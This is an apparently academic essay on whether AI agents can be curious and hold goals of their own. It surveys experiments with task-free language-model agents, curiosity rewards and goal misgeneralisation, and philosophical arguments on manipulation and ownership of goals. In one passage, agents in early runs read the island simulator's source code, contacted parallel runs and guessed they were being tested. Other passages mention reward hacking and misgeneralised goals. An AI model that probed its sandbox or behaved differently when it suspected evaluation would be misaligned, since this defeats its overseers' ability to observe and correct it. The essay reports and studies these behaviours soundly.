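Many agents save notes between runs. An agent might note that holiday trains in Taiwan sell out quickly, and the next night's run would start with that note in the prompt. The model's weights would be the same, but the agent as a whole would know something new.

Amayuelas and colleagues doubt that existing systems of this kind are curious. They discuss Reflexion, which stores written reflections on its past failures, and Voyager, which builds a library of skills in code. Neither predicts what its surroundings will do and then checks the prediction, so neither can choose actions that would improve its predictions. But this is an objection to what the notes contain and how the agent uses them, because the framework allows the predicting part of a system to consist of written hypotheses.

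Levy and colleagues built a system that works this way. It explores a text-based simulation of a room containing water, seeds and baby animals. One language model predicts the result of each action using a written list of hypotheses, and another rewrites the list to fit what has happened so far. A small separate network chooses the actions and gets a reward when the first model gave the result a low probability. The language models' weights never change. The correct result of watering a seed was among the first model's three most likely predictions 74% of the time with the hypotheses, and never without them.

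A reward for learning progress did much worse, at 3%. This version measured progress as the change in the probability the model assigned to the same event under the old and new hypotheses. The estimates were noisy, and the agent spent most of its time moving from one object to another. The reward for prediction error had an advantage in this room because the more complicated events happened to be the hardest to predict. Learning progress is a better measure of what there is to learn, but an agent can follow it only if it can estimate it well.

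The notes also depended on how the room's descriptions were worded. When Levy and colleagues changed the wording, the model's success at predicting that anything would grow fell to zero. The model had often recorded examples as hypotheses instead of general rules.

Amayuelas and colleagues suggest tests that would work for any agent with notes. To check whether the agent retains what it learned, one could clear its prompt and see whether its predictions are still better than before, then delete its notes as well and see whether the improvement disappears. To check whether it acts to learn, one could offer it two equally useful actions and see whether it picks the more informative one, and whether it stops doing so when someone switches off its reward for learning. An agent with a file of notes could easily pass the retention test. Notes can also support the other commitments if the agent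 uses them to make and check predictions and to decide what to look at next, but a simple diary of past searches would not do that. The model can read only so much text at once, which limits how much notes can help.

### The engineer who wrote the reward

An engineer wrote each of these curiosity rewards, or at least the program that computes it. Samuel could have said that the wish to learn is an intention the programmer specified in advance, and that everything the agent investigates follows from a subsidiary intention derived from it. If so, curious machines do not refute the source step of the old argument.

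Barto gives reason to doubt that this sets machines apart from animals. He argues that evolution built reward systems into animals, including rewards for exploration and play, because what animals learn that way helps them survive and reproduce later. Food is tied directly to reproductive success and play only remotely, so he thinks extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ only in degree. He also says every reward signal originates inside the organism, because the animal's own brain turns an outside event, such as a pat on the head, into a reward.

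An engineer doesn't have to write the reward by hand. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat the reward as something that evolutionary pressure can design. In their experiments, which Barto also describes, a program searched through many possible reward functions, let simulated agents learn from each one, and scored the agents by a separate measure of fitness across different environments. Rewards for activities such as exploration could produce fitter agents than rewards for basic needs alone. People still wrote the measure of fitness, so human choice still influenced the drive, but less directly. The ownership step addresses whether a drive with this origin can be the agent's own.

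Giving a system a drive is also different from choosing what it will investigate. The formula for learning progress does not specify mazes, trains or any other subject. What the agent explores depends on the formula, what it already knows and what is around it. Two identical agents in different mazes will learn different things, and each will move on once it has learned its maze. Parents who raise a daughter to be curious decide much less about what she will study than parents who raise her to be a doctor.

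Sometimes a drive leads to behaviour that its designers never wanted. Burda and colleagues saw an agent pace between two rooms, which they had not wanted. They also saw agents that had collected all the points they could reliably get start jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such danger was rare in their experience. The asking step requires the goal that people supplied to settle what the agent does, and here much depended on the agent's history and surroundings. A defender of the step might answer that the formula and the game together settled everything the agent did, but the step requires the goal alone to do so.

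Engineers can still partly choose what an agent investigates when they decide what counts as learning. The better version of learning progress in Levy and colleagues' experiment relied on six kinds of event that the researchers had picked by hand. Pathak and colleagues designed their reward to ignore moving leaves because leaves don't affect the agent, but a botanist might have wanted an agent that kept watching them.

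## What AI agents do when they are given no task

Unlike the curious agent that played Super Mario Bros., language-model agents usually get no reward for exploring while they work. An obvious way to test the old argument is therefore to give one no task and see whether it tries to find anything out. This is difficult because the agent still needs a prompt, and even a prompt that assigns no task may suggest one. If the agent is told to explore, for example, it can choose what to look into but not whether to look into anything. It can make both choices if it is told to do what it wants.

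### Eighteen runs with no outside task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, September 2025) describes 18 runs of agents built on six large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became the starting point of the next. The agents' only tools let them store and search notes and message a human operator, who replied briefly and only when an agent wrote first.

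Szeider told each agent in its prompt, "You have no external task and can do what you want." But he also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and wrote that "you must proactively choose what to explore". The agents were therefore following an instruction to explore, though they were free to choose the subject.

In seven runs, the agents gave themselves projects. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, chose a project on ant colonies. Ants leave scent trails that lead other ants to food, and programmers have copied this method to find good routes through networks. The agent proposed a second scent that would repel ants from bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a program to test the idea, but had no way to run the program.

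In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. An agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability in complex systems. It began instead by reading its notes about itself, so it revised the experiment to predict only the kind of action it would take.

In the remaining seven runs, the agents mostly reflected on their own nature. One agent applied to itself the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced.

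In 11 of the 18 runs the agents took themselves as their subject, but almost everything specific in the prompt was about the agent itself: its cycles, memories and operator. The operator's replies may also have influenced the choice of subject. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

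The set-up cannot explain why the models differed, though, since they all had the same prompt and tools. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. This consistency may partly reflect the models' temperature, which controls how random their outputs are and which Szeider set at or near zero. Yet xAI's Grok 4, also at zero, showed a different one of the three behaviours in each run. Szeider thinks the agents most plausibly behaved as they did because the models had trained on text written by people.

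### How much the wording matters

The wording of the prompt made a large difference to how a much smaller model behaved. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent on Qwen3-4B and told it to propose a task of its own whenever the user gave it none. The agent could list, read and write files, including its own source code. It explored them only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones.

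The tasks the agent invented were fairly conventional. Over several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a converter from Celsius to Fahrenheit. As Nachkov and colleagues point out, these exercises are common in the text that models learn from. If the agent did not record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same one again.

Other models look around without encouragement. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or fairly old, folders of invented but realistic public records, such as city budget proposals. Three versions of the prompt assigned no task: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs. Each version was used in a third of them, so even if every agent told to explore read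 the records, about 95% of the others must have done so.

Without a task, agents used what they read to create a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7% of runs, compared with 86.0% when the prompt asked for a short summary of the files. In about a third of the runs without a task, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, which is roughly what the old argument would predict. However, the same models wrote this in only 1.2% of runs when given the same prompts in a nearly empty folder. Perhaps records that look like office work suggest that somebody is in charge and will give instructions.

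The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. Without a task, Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of runs, though often only generic filler. Kozachek and Srivastava also tried a stronger hint, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." For the nine models they could compare directly, the hint barely changed how often the agents produced anything, and the agents read the records slightly less often.

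Opening a file is weak evidence of curiosity, since most of the actions available to these agents involved files. The agents spent more than a quarter of their turns rereading files. Those files changed only if the agent edited them, so rereading could remind it of something but not give it new information.

Developers can also put hints outside the prompt. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began when the system detected that its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Nobody gave the agent a task, but it chose its work using built-in routines for patrolling and self-improvement, so its developers had already decided what kind of work it would do.

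### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most detailed study of agents without a task. In the study, 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on a separate copy of a simulated island. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and an agent could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The agent received a text description of where everything was, but no images. Every hour, the researchers' program cleared the agent's prompt and restored the island, but the agent kept a folder of its notes and any programs it had written.

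The agents stacked towers, climbed, and arranged cubes into clocks, hearts and constellations. One stood the ring on a hill as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. Another drew a figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours, checking its list of earlier figures each time to choose a new one.

The agents also ran experiments. One agent noticed that a block went unusually far when it threw the block while jumping. Without being asked, it guessed that thrown objects pick up the thrower's speed and tested the idea. If the guess was right, a block thrown during a fall should not rise as far. At the same low throwing speed, blocks reached a height of 8.77 when thrown from the ground, 25.62 in the middle of a jump and 8.07 during a fall.

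Six of the 13 agents discovered the jumping throw, which Cloos and colleagues had not known their simulator allowed. The researchers had used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write the island's code from a general description, and Codex had added the rule about the thrower's speed without being asked. Samuel held that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, but in this case Codex, rather than a person, had put the rule in.

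To find out whether the agents had learned anything useful, Cloos and colleagues gave them four tasks and compared them with 13 identical agents that had never been on the island. Each agent had an hour per task. Asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of the 13 newcomers. The twelve cubes are enough for only two such towers, so to build more, an agent had to discover that throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. Experienced agents also got more objects onto the Spire, the island's highest point, averaging 10.3 to the newcomers' 3.5, and were more likely to succeed at throwing a block onto it from below. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

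The model's weights never changed, so the difference had to come from the notes. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by editing the notes. When they removed every mention of making cubes with the rock from what one agent had written, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Another agent needed about a minute to throw a block onto the Spire, but it needed 19 minutes once they had erased the jumping throw from its notes.

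Some of the notes were wrong, which can lead an agent that chooses its own questions to abandon one too early. One agent had recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted this note. Another wrote that jumping was useless for climbing, marked the claim as verified, and advised itself not to waste time on it. That agent never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours, although other agents jumped onto them repeatedly.

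### Taking away the curious persona

On the project's website, also called *Is this Machine Playing?*, the team writes that the agent had "a curious disposition and no goal". The disposition came from a file that the agents received at the start of every session. The file included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." and "You love exploring and learning new things." An agent that runs experiments after reading this may just be playing the character it was given.

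Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents on the same model for 30 hours without the file. They also replaced their own part of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each session. The original called the agent "a being living in your world", named it Eko, and told it to take on the persona in the file. The replacement told the agent only where its folder was, that the folder would persist between sessions, and how to find the instructions for controlling its body. Cloos and colleagues report no clear difference in the range of activities these agents took up.

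This is the best evidence in these studies against the idea that agents explore only because somebody hinted that they should. But the comparison involved just five agents, and a language model checked their notes mainly against a list of activities that the researchers had compiled from the earlier runs. That method can show that the new agents did many of the same kinds of things, but it is a poor measure of how much time they spent on each or how eagerly they experimented.

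Some hints also remained, because the agents kept their two note files and the instructions that came with them. One file was for techniques and knowledge. Its instructions suggested labelling entries as verified facts, mistakes or hypotheses, and recording what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. This is close to a request for experiments, though not for bowling or constellations.

Although the agents found plenty to do, they often stopped and waited for a user. Each time, a program replied with another hint: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Without some such message, the run would have ended there. Even with it, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers cleared their prompts every hour.

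The curious persona did not make every model explore widely. Cloos and colleagues gave the same file to five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five running on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both groups took up far fewer kinds of activity. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. These agents ran in different coding programs with different default instructions, so the models may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the words "naturally curious" had much less effect on them than one would expect if those words were the main cause of the exploration.

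### A free choice of potions

Unlike the island study, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. Five models and 175 people took part in a simpler experiment, a game about brewing potions. The player chooses one of six potions and then guesses its recipe, which consists of two or four ingredients in the right order. The flask fills if the guess is right and stays empty if it is wrong. After a short practice, the player has 144 turns and can choose any potion each time. The player then takes a surprise test on all six recipes.

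The models were told that they were "participating in an alchemy game where you create potions by combining ingredients". Before each free turn, the prompt included the question, "Which potion would you like to create?" The models were not instructed to explore, learn every recipe or fill as many flasks as possible. Like the models, the people did not know about the test, and they received nothing extra for learning the recipes.

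Molinaro and colleagues measured the variety of a player's choices by their entropy:

```
Entropy = − Σ p × ln p
```

Here p is the share of turns on which the player chose a particular potion, and the sum runs over the potions the player chose. The entropy is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion and about 1.79 for a player who chooses all six equally often. Each model played 50 times, and the table gives averages.

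| Player | Chose the same potion as last time | Variety (0 to 1.79) | Correct recipes on free turns | Correct recipes on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 35% | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept using it. It succeeded more than twice as often as people did on the free turns, but afterward it knew about one recipe in six. Repeating a known recipe that never changes provides no new information, so most of GPT-5's turns taught it nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept choosing the first potion on the list even though its guesses kept failing. Centaur, which its developers trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, switched potions often but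 learned little.

Molinaro and colleagues compare GPT-5's behaviour to reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. That seems a little unfair, because they had told GPT-5 that the game was about creating potions, and it created potions. Repeating a familiar recipe is not cheating, though it does not show much curiosity.

GPT-5 had been running with minimal reasoning. When Molinaro and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, it still repeated its last choice 98% of the time. They also gave the newer GPT-5.4 a browser and let it play the same online version as the people. It repeated its last choice 84% of the time and got only 18% of the final test right.

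Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It varied its choices almost as much as people did and learned nearly every recipe, though no one had told it the recipes would matter later. So a model can explore a set of goals broadly without a hint to do so. In a second game, about filling fishing nets, Gemini again resembled people, but Molinaro and colleagues could not rule out that it had trained on published data from that game.

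### Initiative, obedience or habit

When an agent without a task starts looking into something, it may be showing initiative, following a hint in its instructions, or repeating habits it learned from human text. The evidence that an agent is following a hint is strongest for the small agent that Nachkov and colleagues built, which looked at files only if the researchers encouraged it to. The evidence is much weaker for Opus 4.7, which took up a similar range of activities on the island with or without the curious persona.

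Claude Sonnet 4.5's results varied so much between experiments that it is hard to judge from any one of them. In the potion game it kept returning to the first item on a list. Cloos and colleagues also ran it on the island with the curious persona, where it invented activities that met their criteria for play, though less often than Opus did. In the public records study, where it was prompted to see what needed doing, it worked on at least one of the problems hidden in the files in 87% of runs. Sonnet may need a hint, or a list of six potions may give it less to be curious about. Running it on the island without the persona would be a good way to find out, but none of these studies did that.

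Even an agent that is following a hint has to decide what to look into. The words "naturally curious" do not mention throwing blocks while falling. In early runs, before Cloos and colleagues isolated the agents properly, some of them read the island's source code, or found other runs going on in parallel and began interacting with them. Some inferred from the surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. The researchers had not wanted any of this and took steps to stop it. (Agents that suspect an experiment may also try to do what they think the experimenters hope to see, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret.)

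This is a problem for the asking step of the old argument, because an instruction that amounts to "do whatever you want" determines very little about what the agent looks into. A defender could reply that a request to explore is also a goal, and that everything the agent looked into served it, but anything else it might have looked into would have served it too. Whether an agent looked into ant colonies or the Ship of Theseus depended mostly on which model was running, and on the island it also depended on what each agent had already seen and written down.

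Habit explains the differences between models well. It also explains why so much of what the agents made looks familiar, such as password generators, a Christmas tree made of blocks, and Orion. No training text described this island, and Cloos and colleagues argue that replaying memorised examples cannot fully explain what the agents did, since they learned things there that helped them later. They are right that the agents had not memorised the answers they found, but the questions the agents asked could still reflect a habit, because human writing is full of people who notice something strange and vary one thing at a time to find out why.

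A learned habit does not rule out initiative. A woman may read the back of every cereal box because her father did, but nobody has to tell her to do it. So of these explanations, only the hint is a direct alternative to initiative. If a model learned its habit of asking questions from people's writing, that supports the source step, because the agent's aims trace back to people, although none of those people chose what it would ask.

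### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could test the effect of hints more thoroughly by varying all the instructions on the island, not just the persona. Some agents would read that they are curious, some would read that they are content to sit still, and some would read nothing about themselves. The note files would start blank. The message that restarts an agent would contain only the time, since "Please don't stop" is itself an instruction. If agents explored only because of hints, those told they are content to sit still would stop exploring, and those told nothing would explore much less.

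Such a test would also need a better measure of curiosity than a count of activities. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest a choice between two equally useful actions, which would suit the island well. The agent could have already tried one action many times, while the other could settle something its notes list as uncertain. A curious agent should prefer the second whichever instructions it is given, and should lose interest once it has the answer.

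Separating habit from a more general wish to learn would be harder. Researchers could give the objects meaningless names, so that nothing is called a Spire and there is no obvious ring to throw things through. Molinaro and colleagues did something similar, replacing the names of potions and ingredients with invented words, and the models' choices hardly changed. Researchers could also give the island physical laws that contradict ordinary experience. An agent that relied on familiar themes would go on making hearts and playing bowling, whereas one that wanted to understand its world would spend more time on whatever surprised it. But even the second agent might have learned from human text to investigate surprises. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different texts and compare their curiosity, which would take far more resources than changing a prompt.

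*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) proposes a different test, which removes all triggers, including the restart message, and checks whether a system keeps doing things that come from its own internal state. Presgraves, the only judge, found that five of six systems fail and the sixth, Presgraves's own, passes. The island agents would probably fail too, since they kept stopping. But the test concerns what keeps an agent running, not who chooses its questions. Presgraves partly allows for this by distinguishing a clock that only gives a system time to compute from one that determines what it does. A restart message containing only the time would be a clock of the first kind.

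By December 2026, AI companies had released newer models than any that these researchers left without a task, and the newer ones may behave differently. On the island, Opus 4.7 accumulated about five times as much playful activity as the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, as scored by the model that Cloos and colleagues used as a judge. But in the potion game, GPT-5.4 was almost as repetitive as GPT-5. Repeating the island runs with current models and different instructions would not be very expensive, since Cloos and colleagues estimate that all the runs in their paper cost about $8,000 in model usage fees.

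## Whether a goal that came from people can be the system's own

Suppose an agent bowls a rock at cubes because human writing is full of games. It chose the activity itself, but its interest in games came from people. The source step of the old argument is the claim that all of a machine's goals come from people, either directly or through design and training. The ownership step is the claim that a goal that came from someone else is not the machine's own. Someone who accepts both can grant that a machine starts itself, chooses its own questions and does things nobody expected, and still hold that it only pursues other people's goals.

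### Popa's argument from design

Elena Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) defends this view while accepting that machines can act. Popa imagines a program that uses machine learning to monitor a patient's mental health. It has no complete list of warning signs, so it learns to recognise them from what the patient tells it. When the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the patient accordingly. Popa argues that it errs on that side because its designers wanted people to seek help, and that the program's workings alone cannot explain this.

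Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that counts as an agent, and not just as a tool, pursues goals under changing conditions and may even set some.
2. The goals it sets for itself are subgoals, which serve higher goals that people built into its design and training.
3. The norms by which it succeeds or fails also come from people.
4. Its higher goals therefore belong to the people who researched, designed and approved it.
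5. Since people set the goals, only people can bear moral responsibility for what the machine does in pursuing them.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The program might set itself the goal of getting a patient to ring a helpline tonight, but Popa would treat this as a means to the designers' goal of better mental health. She extends the point to artificial organisms that can reproduce. If scientists gave them this ability because it took fewer resources than building every generation from scratch, in her view the research project explains why the organisms have offspring. That is convincing for the first generation, but by the thousandth the organisms might be doing many things that had nothing to do with saving resources.

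Popa relied on a 2019 review that found that most existing approaches did not show a machine identifying its own goals. Researchers have since built agents that identify their own goals, such as the one that set itself the goal of growing a plant in a simulated room. Popa could call this a subgoal of whatever the researchers hoped to learn, but the agent knew nothing about their hopes, so it cannot have adopted the goal to fulfill them.

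Popa's main concern is responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap", because nobody controls their behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it. Suppose the monitoring program prematurely classifies a patient as feeling better, so it recommends nothing and the patient falls ill again. She replies that the program failed at the task people gave it, so responsibility can go to those who designed and trained it, and perhaps to the doctors who thought it suitable for this patient.

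Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. On the traditional account she uses, an action starts from an agent's beliefs, desires and "intending to act". These cause a bodily movement, which affects someone who can benefit or suffer from it. Johnson grants that computers can meet every part of this account except the mental states. Even if they had beliefs and desires, she argues, they would lack the intending to act, which comes from freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, but only John forms the intention to shoot her. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious.

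Johnson thinks that whenever a machine does something, its designer, its user and the machine are all at work. A landmine may kill a child many years after a battle. Nobody wanted that child dead, but the intentions of the designer and the soldiers explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson applies the same analysis to a program that looks for vulnerable computers, infects them and improves its technique as it goes, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn".

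This is a good account of blame, since anyone who releases such a program takes a risk with other people's computers and should answer for it. Johnson's case against machine freedom is weaker. She writes that we cannot know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters, but concludes that computers can never be moral agents on their own. If we can't know, the conclusion should be more cautious.

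Rehak (2025) gives a more recent and blunter version of this argument in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, writing that AI systems "get their 'intentions' set externally" and that a chatbot's output varies because its developers deliberately built in some randomness. Rehak regards talk of machine agency as a distraction from the companies and authorities that deploy these systems for their own purposes. "Set externally" fairly describes a system's instructions and reward, but what the system pursues after training can differ from both.

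### Goals that nobody intended

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran and dodged skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

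A later test shows that the coin had little effect on the agent's behavior. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent in *CoinRun* (2023) picked up the coin in 59.1% of the levels where the coin had been moved. A baseline agent that ignored the coin still picked it up in 55.5% by running into it. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

One might doubt that running to the right is a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues offer a test, which resembles Dennett's intentional stance:

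```
The system gets little reward in the new situation, and on average
P_agent(τ) > P_device(τ)
```

Here τ is the system's behaviour. P_agent is the probability of that behaviour if the system were pursuing some goal, and P_device is its probability if the system were following a rule without trying to achieve anything. Langosco and colleagues computed these quantities only for a simple grid world. For CoinRun they ran further experiments, which suggested that the agent was trying to move right rather than, for example, to reach a wall.

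Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with Popa's argument. An agent in a maze collected keys and used them to open chests, and it got a reward only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It still pursued what had been a means to an end in training when doing so no longer served that end. This conflicts with Popa's second premise, that a machine's own goals serve the goals people gave it.

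People caused these goals. They wrote the reward, and in CoinRun they kept the coin at the right-hand end of the level. Even a small change to the training levels could change the goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of them, the agent became much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. But nobody wanted an agent that ran past coins. A father who wants his daughter to love reading, and pays her for every book, may end up with a daughter who loves money. He caused this, but it would be odd to say that her love of money was his goal.

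Popa partly answers this with the example of a Mars rover that learns its own ways of exploring and falls into a hole. The fall counts as a failure because the designers wanted the rover to explore, so their goal still belongs in the explanation, and they should build a better rover. Similarly, we can call the CoinRun agent's goal wrong only because we know what its trainers wanted. This shows that people judge the machine by their own goals, but not that the machine has those goals. The source step is therefore true if it means that people's actions led to whatever the machine pursues, but false if it means that the machine pursues something a person wanted.

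The same thing can happen outside video games. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the ways general-purpose AI may acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Language models also generalise in unintended ways. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses models that misbehave across many subjects after further training on a narrow one, such as harmful advice. The coin remains the clearest case because it is harder to say exactly what goal a language model has picked up.

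### Drives from evolution and upbringing

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people. Evolution favoured those who left the most descendants, but people tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they leave. Nobody chose to find sugar pleasant or to be curious as a baby, and parents, teachers and friends strongly shape most later ambitions. If a goal must have no outside source to be one's own, people have no goals of their own either.

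Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, distinguishes between intelligence that realises a purpose given to it by something else and intelligence that realises a purpose it gave itself. The distinction is useful, but it is hard to find a human purpose that is purely self-given. A woman may decide for herself to become a surgeon, but she does so partly because she likes difficult work and wants to help people, and she did not choose to have those motives.

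Samuel replied in 1960 that anyone who thinks this way must regard the human will as an illusion, but that does not follow. In the comparison with evolution, the surgeon still wants to operate, even though her desire has outside causes. Her will would be an illusion only if a real will had to be free of such causes, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Some philosophers hold that nobody has the kind of free will that would make people deserve blame. Their view doesn't support Samuel's contrast between people and machines, because it implies that both lack this kind of free will. However, almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a survey that List cites described themselves as compatibilists, who hold that people could be free even if earlier events determined everything they do.

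Popa's reply is better than Samuel's. She contrasts biological goals, which come from an interaction of nature and nurture, with a machine's goals, which designers set for their own purposes. Evolution has no purposes, so hunger does not serve anybody else's plan. But some people's goals do come from someone else's plan. Parents who raised their daughter to be a doctor, for example, may have chosen that career before she could talk.

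### Ernie and Professor Plum

Philosophers have thought hard about people whose motives someone else planned, mostly to test compatibilism. In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess named Diana creates the zygote that will grow into a man named Ernie. Earlier events determine everything in their universe, and Diana knows enough to predict what will follow. She arranges the zygote's atoms so that Ernie will do a particular thing thirty years later. He grows up sane and self-controlled, deliberates well, and does that thing for reasons that seem good to him.

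*Zygote Argument Remixed*, published in *Analysis*, quotes Mele's premises. The first is that Ernie is neither free nor responsible, because of how his zygote came about. The second is that his zygote does not differ significantly, as far as freedom and responsibility go, from any normal zygote in a universe of this kind. If both are true, nobody in such a universe is free.

Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion through four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills a woman named White for selfish reasons, after thinking it over:

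1. Neuroscientists intervene directly in Plum's brain and make his reasoning more selfish.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing, but earlier events determine everything he does.

Most people would not blame Plum in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible, so he is not responsible in the fourth case either.

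Compatibilists reply in two ways, which they call soft-line and hard-line. Soft-line compatibilists hold that manipulation by another agent undermines responsibility, but that ordinary causes with no agent behind them do not. Huoranszki, in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency*, takes the related position that people's lack of control over their own zygote threatens their responsibility only in exceptional conditions. Hard-line compatibilists hold that Ernie and Plum are responsible, provided they meet every condition that an ordinary responsible adult meets.

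John Martin Fischer argues for the hard-line view of Ernie. In his example, a couple conceive Ernie by accident, and he grows up and acts exactly as before. A compatibilist has no reason to excuse this Ernie. Adding a goddess who planned it all changes nothing about how he deliberates, so Fischer sees no reason for it to excuse him. Fischer seems right about Ernie's abilities, though many people will still feel that it matters whether somebody planned his life.

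Defenders of the manipulation arguments have also changed their approach. *Manipulation and Moral Standing* focuses on whether the manipulator may blame the manipulated person, rather than on whether others may. It would be outrageous for Diana to blame Ernie for doing what she created him to do. An incompatibilist can explain this by saying that Ernie is not to blame, but a compatibilist can answer that Diana has merely lost the right to complain. Similarly, a company would be in a poor position to blame a model for something it had trained the model to do.

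A language model resembles Plum in the second and third cases, since other people gave it its dispositions before it could object. If the hard-line reply is right, a planned origin doesn't block the ownership step for machines or anyone else. If Pereboom is right, origins undermine responsibility for everyone, so machines are no worse off than people. Only the soft-line reply supports a contrast between machines and people, on the grounds that another agent planned the machine's dispositions.

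That contrast has some force for goals a company planned, such as being helpful to users. It has much less for the goal of running right, because nobody planned it. Diana knew what Ernie would do thirty years later, but the people who train AI systems often have to test them to find out what they have made. The less they foresaw a machine's goal, the more it resembles a person's taste for sugar, which nobody planned either.

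These arguments are about whether Ernie and Plum are free and deserve blame, so they also don't show that a planned goal belongs to the planner. The neuroscientists may be generous, and even someone who excuses Plum would probably say that the selfishness is his, in the sense that it guides his choices and might ruin his friendships.

### Making a goal one's own

Some philosophers think that a goal becomes a person's own because of how she relates to it now. Harry Frankfurt's best-known example compares drug addicts. One wishes that her craving would not move her to act. Another has the same craving and is glad to be moved by it. Frankfurt held that the second identifies with her desire and the first is more like a bystander to hers, regardless of how either became addicted.

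To endorse a goal in this way, an AI system would need attitudes towards its own goals, and these attitudes would have to affect which goals it acts on. The overnight agent would begin to meet this condition if it noticed from its records that it kept opening sensational news stories, judged that this was a poor way to help its user, and rewrote its notes so that it stopped. It would not be enough for the agent to write that it values being helpful, because developers train models to produce such sentences. A better test would be to give the agent a real opportunity to drop a goal and check whether it makes the same choice under many different prompts.

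The usual objection is that a manipulator could implant the endorsement along with the goal. A company could do the same by training a model both to serve users and to approve of serving them. Cyr defends Frankfurt in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, using fiction about artificial minds, including Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", and a story by Greg Egan. In Egan's story, a man with brain damage receives an implant that scientists based on the brains of thousands of dead people. At first he enjoys everything equally, then he becomes able to adjust what he enjoys. His tastes began with other people, rather like a language model's, but he seems able to make some of them his own.

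Egan's character can try out a taste, compare it with others and reject it. A model that approves of whatever its developers reward cannot judge its goals independently in this way, and its approval of a goal adds little to having the goal.

Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process that leads to an action responds to reasons. A process is weakly responsive if, in at least one possible situation, the agent would recognise a good enough reason to do otherwise and act on it. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks that weak responsiveness is sufficient, and that current language models arguably show some responsiveness already. Developers ask them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. Someone who has to comment on a friend's mediocre novel faces the same difficulty, and has no exact rule for deciding what to say.

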